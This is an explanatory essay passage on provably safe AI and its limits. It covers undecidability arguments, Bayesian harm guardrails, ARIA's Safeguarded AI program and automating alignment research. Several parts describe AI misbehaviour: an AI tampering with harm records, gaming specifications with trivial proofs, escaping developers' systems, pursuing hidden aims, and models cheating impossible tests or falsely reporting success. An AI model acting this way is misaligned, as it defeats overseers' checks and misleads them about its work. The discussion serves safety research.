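Some researchers think computer science has already shown that nobody can build such a verifier. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) concludes that strictly containing a superintelligence is infeasible even in theory. The argument rests on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop, then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

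No checker can decide, for every program, whether it would ever harm people. Suppose one could. For any program Q, we could write a second program that runs Q with no connection to the outside world and launches a missile once Q finishes. The second program does harm exactly when Q finishes, so we could use the checker to decide whether any given program finishes, which is impossible.

This shows that no method works for every program, but a verifier doesn't need a method that does. It can approve the programs it can prove safe and block all the others, including those it can't decide about. It would block some harmless programs but never approve a harmful one, as long as its model and specification were right. Engineers can also design a program so that its safety is easy to prove. The verifier in the car needs only a speed and a distance, so it never analyzes the AI's code.

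Alfonseca and colleagues assume a superintelligence that can run any possible program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Real computers have limited memory. A program with 100 bits of memory, for example, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, so if it gets no new input, it must either stop or repeat a state within that many steps. Whether it stops is therefore decidable in principle, although checking every step could take longer than the age of the universe. In practice, the size of the problem is a bigger obstacle than undecidability.

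*On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes beyond Turing's theorem by claiming that even if someone could build a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a provably safe design could run on a realistic amount of computing power. He also warns that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. These are judgments about how hard the task is, and neither follows from the theorem. But the warning about physics points to a weakness in the world model, which better proofs can't fix.

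### Modeling bodies and societies

Brakes are much easier to model than people. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, for example, a system that makes DNA only if the risk of harmful use is provably below a limit. A direct proof would require the world model to predict what an unfamiliar virus does inside a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, one of the simplest that can live. A person has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for one year would take nearly 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if human cells were as simple as that one and did not affect one another.

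Societies are harder still, since the harm a chatbot's reply does depends on who reads it and how other people respond. Engineers who use formal proofs today claim much less. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified part of the computer system that guided the Perseverance rover to the surface of Mars in 2021, but the proof covered only the system's design, not the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. If so, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

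Omohundro's comparison with mechanical engineering suggests an answer, since someone who knows the load at which a ball bearing fails does not have to simulate its atoms. For DNA, both papers he co-wrote propose a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. This is much simpler than modeling the body, because the machine would only need to compare each order with a list. Such a machine is probably achievable and would be useful, but it wouldn't stop someone from ordering a dangerous virus that was not on the list. A machine that made only sequences already known to be harmless would stop them, but it would also block most new research.

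Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar simplification for human behavior. The model can include everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier must then show that the outcome is acceptable in every case. For example, a car's model can assume that a pedestrian might walk in any direction at up to 3 meters per second. This works because a pedestrian cannot get far in a few seconds. But over a year, someone who reads a chatbot's reply could do almost anything, including start a war. If the model allowed for every possible reaction, the verifier would reject every reply, and leaving out the unlikely reactions would mean having no guarantee about them.

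Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because ruling out every dangerous plan takes a far more complete model than finding one that works. The AI's own model might also be impossible for people to understand. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behavior that was both accurate and understandable would itself amount to artificial general intelligence.

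Their other replies are stronger. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so that others can challenge them. The calculation can also allow for model error. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a million steps, this bound is about 37% if ε is one in a million and 99.9% if it is one in a billion. But ε is hard to know, because nobody can calculate it from the model itself.

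Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think a proof that a superintelligence will behave well is probably impossible even in principle. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the book's website, gives the example of an attack called rowhammer. An engineer could prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program cannot change a certain memory cell, but the proof would hold only for ideal transistors. In a real computer, the program can change that cell by rapidly changing the cells on either side, which causes electrical interference.

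Engineers can add that interference to the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend verifying hardware down to the physical level for this reason. But engineers would still have to think of each such effect before an attacker did. Rowhammer is good evidence against absolute guarantees but weaker evidence against using proofs at all, since an attacker who has to exploit the physics of memory chips has fewer options than one who can exploit an ordinary bug. Yudkowsky and Soares do not demand a proof before anyone builds advanced AI. They approve of society taking justified risks, but they think superintelligence built with current knowledge would almost certainly kill everyone.

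### A bound over many theories

If nobody knows which world model is right, a verifier can consider many at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent*, on which Bengio's guardrail is based, provides the mathematics for this. Like the Bayesian learner in singular learning theory, the verifier starts by giving each theory a weight, called its prior probability, and uses observations to update it to a posterior probability. Suppose three theories remain and an AI proposes an action.

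| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if the theory is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

Adding up the products gives an average chance of harm of about 2.8%, which would be far too low if B or C were true. The first version of the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product, B, and uses its 20% as the bound. That bound is high enough if A or B is true, but not if C is.

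The paper proves that this failure eventually stops if the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. After enough observations, the true theory has the highest posterior probability. From then on, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher chance of harm, so the guardrail's figure can't be lower than the true chance. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so we can't use it to tell whether the bound is valid yet.

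An AI's actions change what it observes next, so its observations are not independent. The true theory may therefore never become the most probable one, but its posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior. For any small probability δ, the chance that its posterior ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the true theory's prior was 1% and δ is 5%, then with probability at least 95%, its posterior never falls below 0.05%. The second version of the guardrail therefore keeps every theory whose posterior is above roughly that level and uses the highest chance of harm among them. It would keep all three theories in the table, and the bound would be 90%.

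This bound holds at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ, but people who want to rule out extinction would not accept a 5% chance that it fails. Reducing δ to one in a million, with the same prior, means keeping theories whose posterior is as low as one in 100 million. A detailed theory of the world would also have a prior far below 1%. If specifying it took 100 yes-or-no choices, each equally likely, the prior would be about 10⁻³⁰. If a guardrail had to consider theories this improbable, almost any action would probably lead to disaster under at least one of them.

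An experiment in the paper shows this trade-off on a small scale. A simulated gambling machine had ten levers whose average payouts depended on ten hidden yes-or-no settings, so there were 1,024 theories. An agent tried to earn high payouts, but the machine exploded if a single payout exceeded a limit. To guarantee a valid bound with 95% probability, the guardrail would have to keep theories with probabilities as low as about one in 20,000. When it kept very improbable theories, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When it kept only the most probable theories, it rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. With cutoffs between these extremes, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

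The proofs assume that the theories can be listed, that the true theory is on the list and has a prior probability above zero, and that someone has specified what counts as harm or can supply data about it. They also assume that the posterior probabilities are exact, but in practice a neural network would have to estimate them. An AI might then learn to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates.

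The paper has an interesting answer to tampering. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. While the records are accurate, the two theories make identical predictions, so no amount of data can show which is right. A cautious guardrail keeps both, and if tampering with the records is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the initial attempt. After one successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence for the wrong theory.

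### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple took the three-part proposal to ARIA, which has committed £59 million to a program called Safeguarded AI. In the program's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann describes the original aims from early 2024. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as power grids under mathematical safety guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks what the AI does. ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

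In late 2025, ARIA canceled a planned £18 million grant for a team to train AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably soon exist anyway. ARIA moved the money into mathematical tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. It later dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser.

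The second reason for the change is more discouraging. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program now aims to make society more resilient. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had also disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. Gatekeepers can't protect people from openly available AI if its users run it without one.

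By the autumn of 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code in millions of Android devices. It was also inviting more teams to build software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team would attack that software. An earlier project had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of drug supply chains. These are useful steps, but demonstrations on important real systems are still a goal for the program's last year. The program ends in 2027 and no longer aims to put a gatekeeper between advanced AI and the world.

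### When proofs become cheap

Cybersecurity suits formal proof because a computer program is already a mathematical object. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core that engineers proved correct in about 20 person-years. In a US military research program, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, including attacks on a helicopter that carries a crew.

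AI is making proofs easier to produce. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI program proved 56.5% of the theorems in MetaMath, a library of machine-checked mathematics, in 2020, and that a Meta program proved 82.6% in 2022. Ammann writes that proofs about software have been hard to extend to larger systems, but that AI could change this. A machine-checked proof may still cover only some of a program's properties. For example, it might show that the program cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, without showing that its answers are correct.

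In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps toward provably safe software were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. AI can now do much of both. A proof checker rejects false proofs, so a dishonest AI gains nothing by writing one. Dalrymple points out that this also makes proofs a good training exercise, because a proof has to cover every case, while an AI can sometimes cheat a set of tests.

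An AI required to prove that its program is safe could exploit a gap in the specification more easily than it could fake the proof. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and an AI could prove that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. People can notice this omission because sorting is simple, but no one has a comparable list of requirements for keeping humanity alive.

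Faster proving doesn't shorten the time people need to check specifications. If a project takes 18 person-years of proving and two of writing and reviewing the specification, eliminating the proving time makes it only ten times as fast. Ammann accepts in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system remains hard. Part of ARIA's money therefore goes to tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

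Proofs about software can still reduce the danger from AI indirectly, by making software more secure. Secure software makes it harder for an AI to escape from a developer's computers or for a thief to steal it. But an AI that people had willingly put in charge of an economy or an army could cause a catastrophe without escaping or being stolen.

### Leaving the rest to AI

If AI can write the proofs, perhaps it can also write the specifications and judge the world models. Several developers and researchers hope that AI will increasingly take over the research on making its successors safe. Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that automating this research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if the AI is not trying to sabotage the work.

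They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear test of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can define exactly what a bus looks like, but people can reliably tell whether there is one in a picture. Supervision is difficult when human judgment is consistently wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the ether. Experiments eventually corrected them, but a mistake about whether a superintelligence is safe might be impossible to correct.

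Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Developers train AI on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves those they don't. AI also makes mistakes that a person would not make. For instance, it might name a file "scheming_test", which would reveal to the model being tested that it was in a test. AI can also produce research faster than people can read it carefully.

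Even if every study is sound, someone has to combine the results. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new AI is secretly pursuing aims of its own. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the AI has no hidden aims. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 against hidden aims, and the chance of them falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may be no stronger evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at 33%. Papers by copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions, and people may not notice which ones.

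The warning is mostly an argument about future systems, though current ones show some of the behavior. When developers gave models impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These failures were easy to catch because someone knew the tasks were impossible.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could train AI on tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't, or they could split a hard judgment into easier ones. The first method requires someone to know that the skill carries over. The second still leaves some smaller questions that are matters of judgment, and their answers will be correlated. Testers can try both methods on research problems whose answers they know but the AI doesn't. They would have no known answer to compare with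 when the question is whether a system more capable than people is safe.
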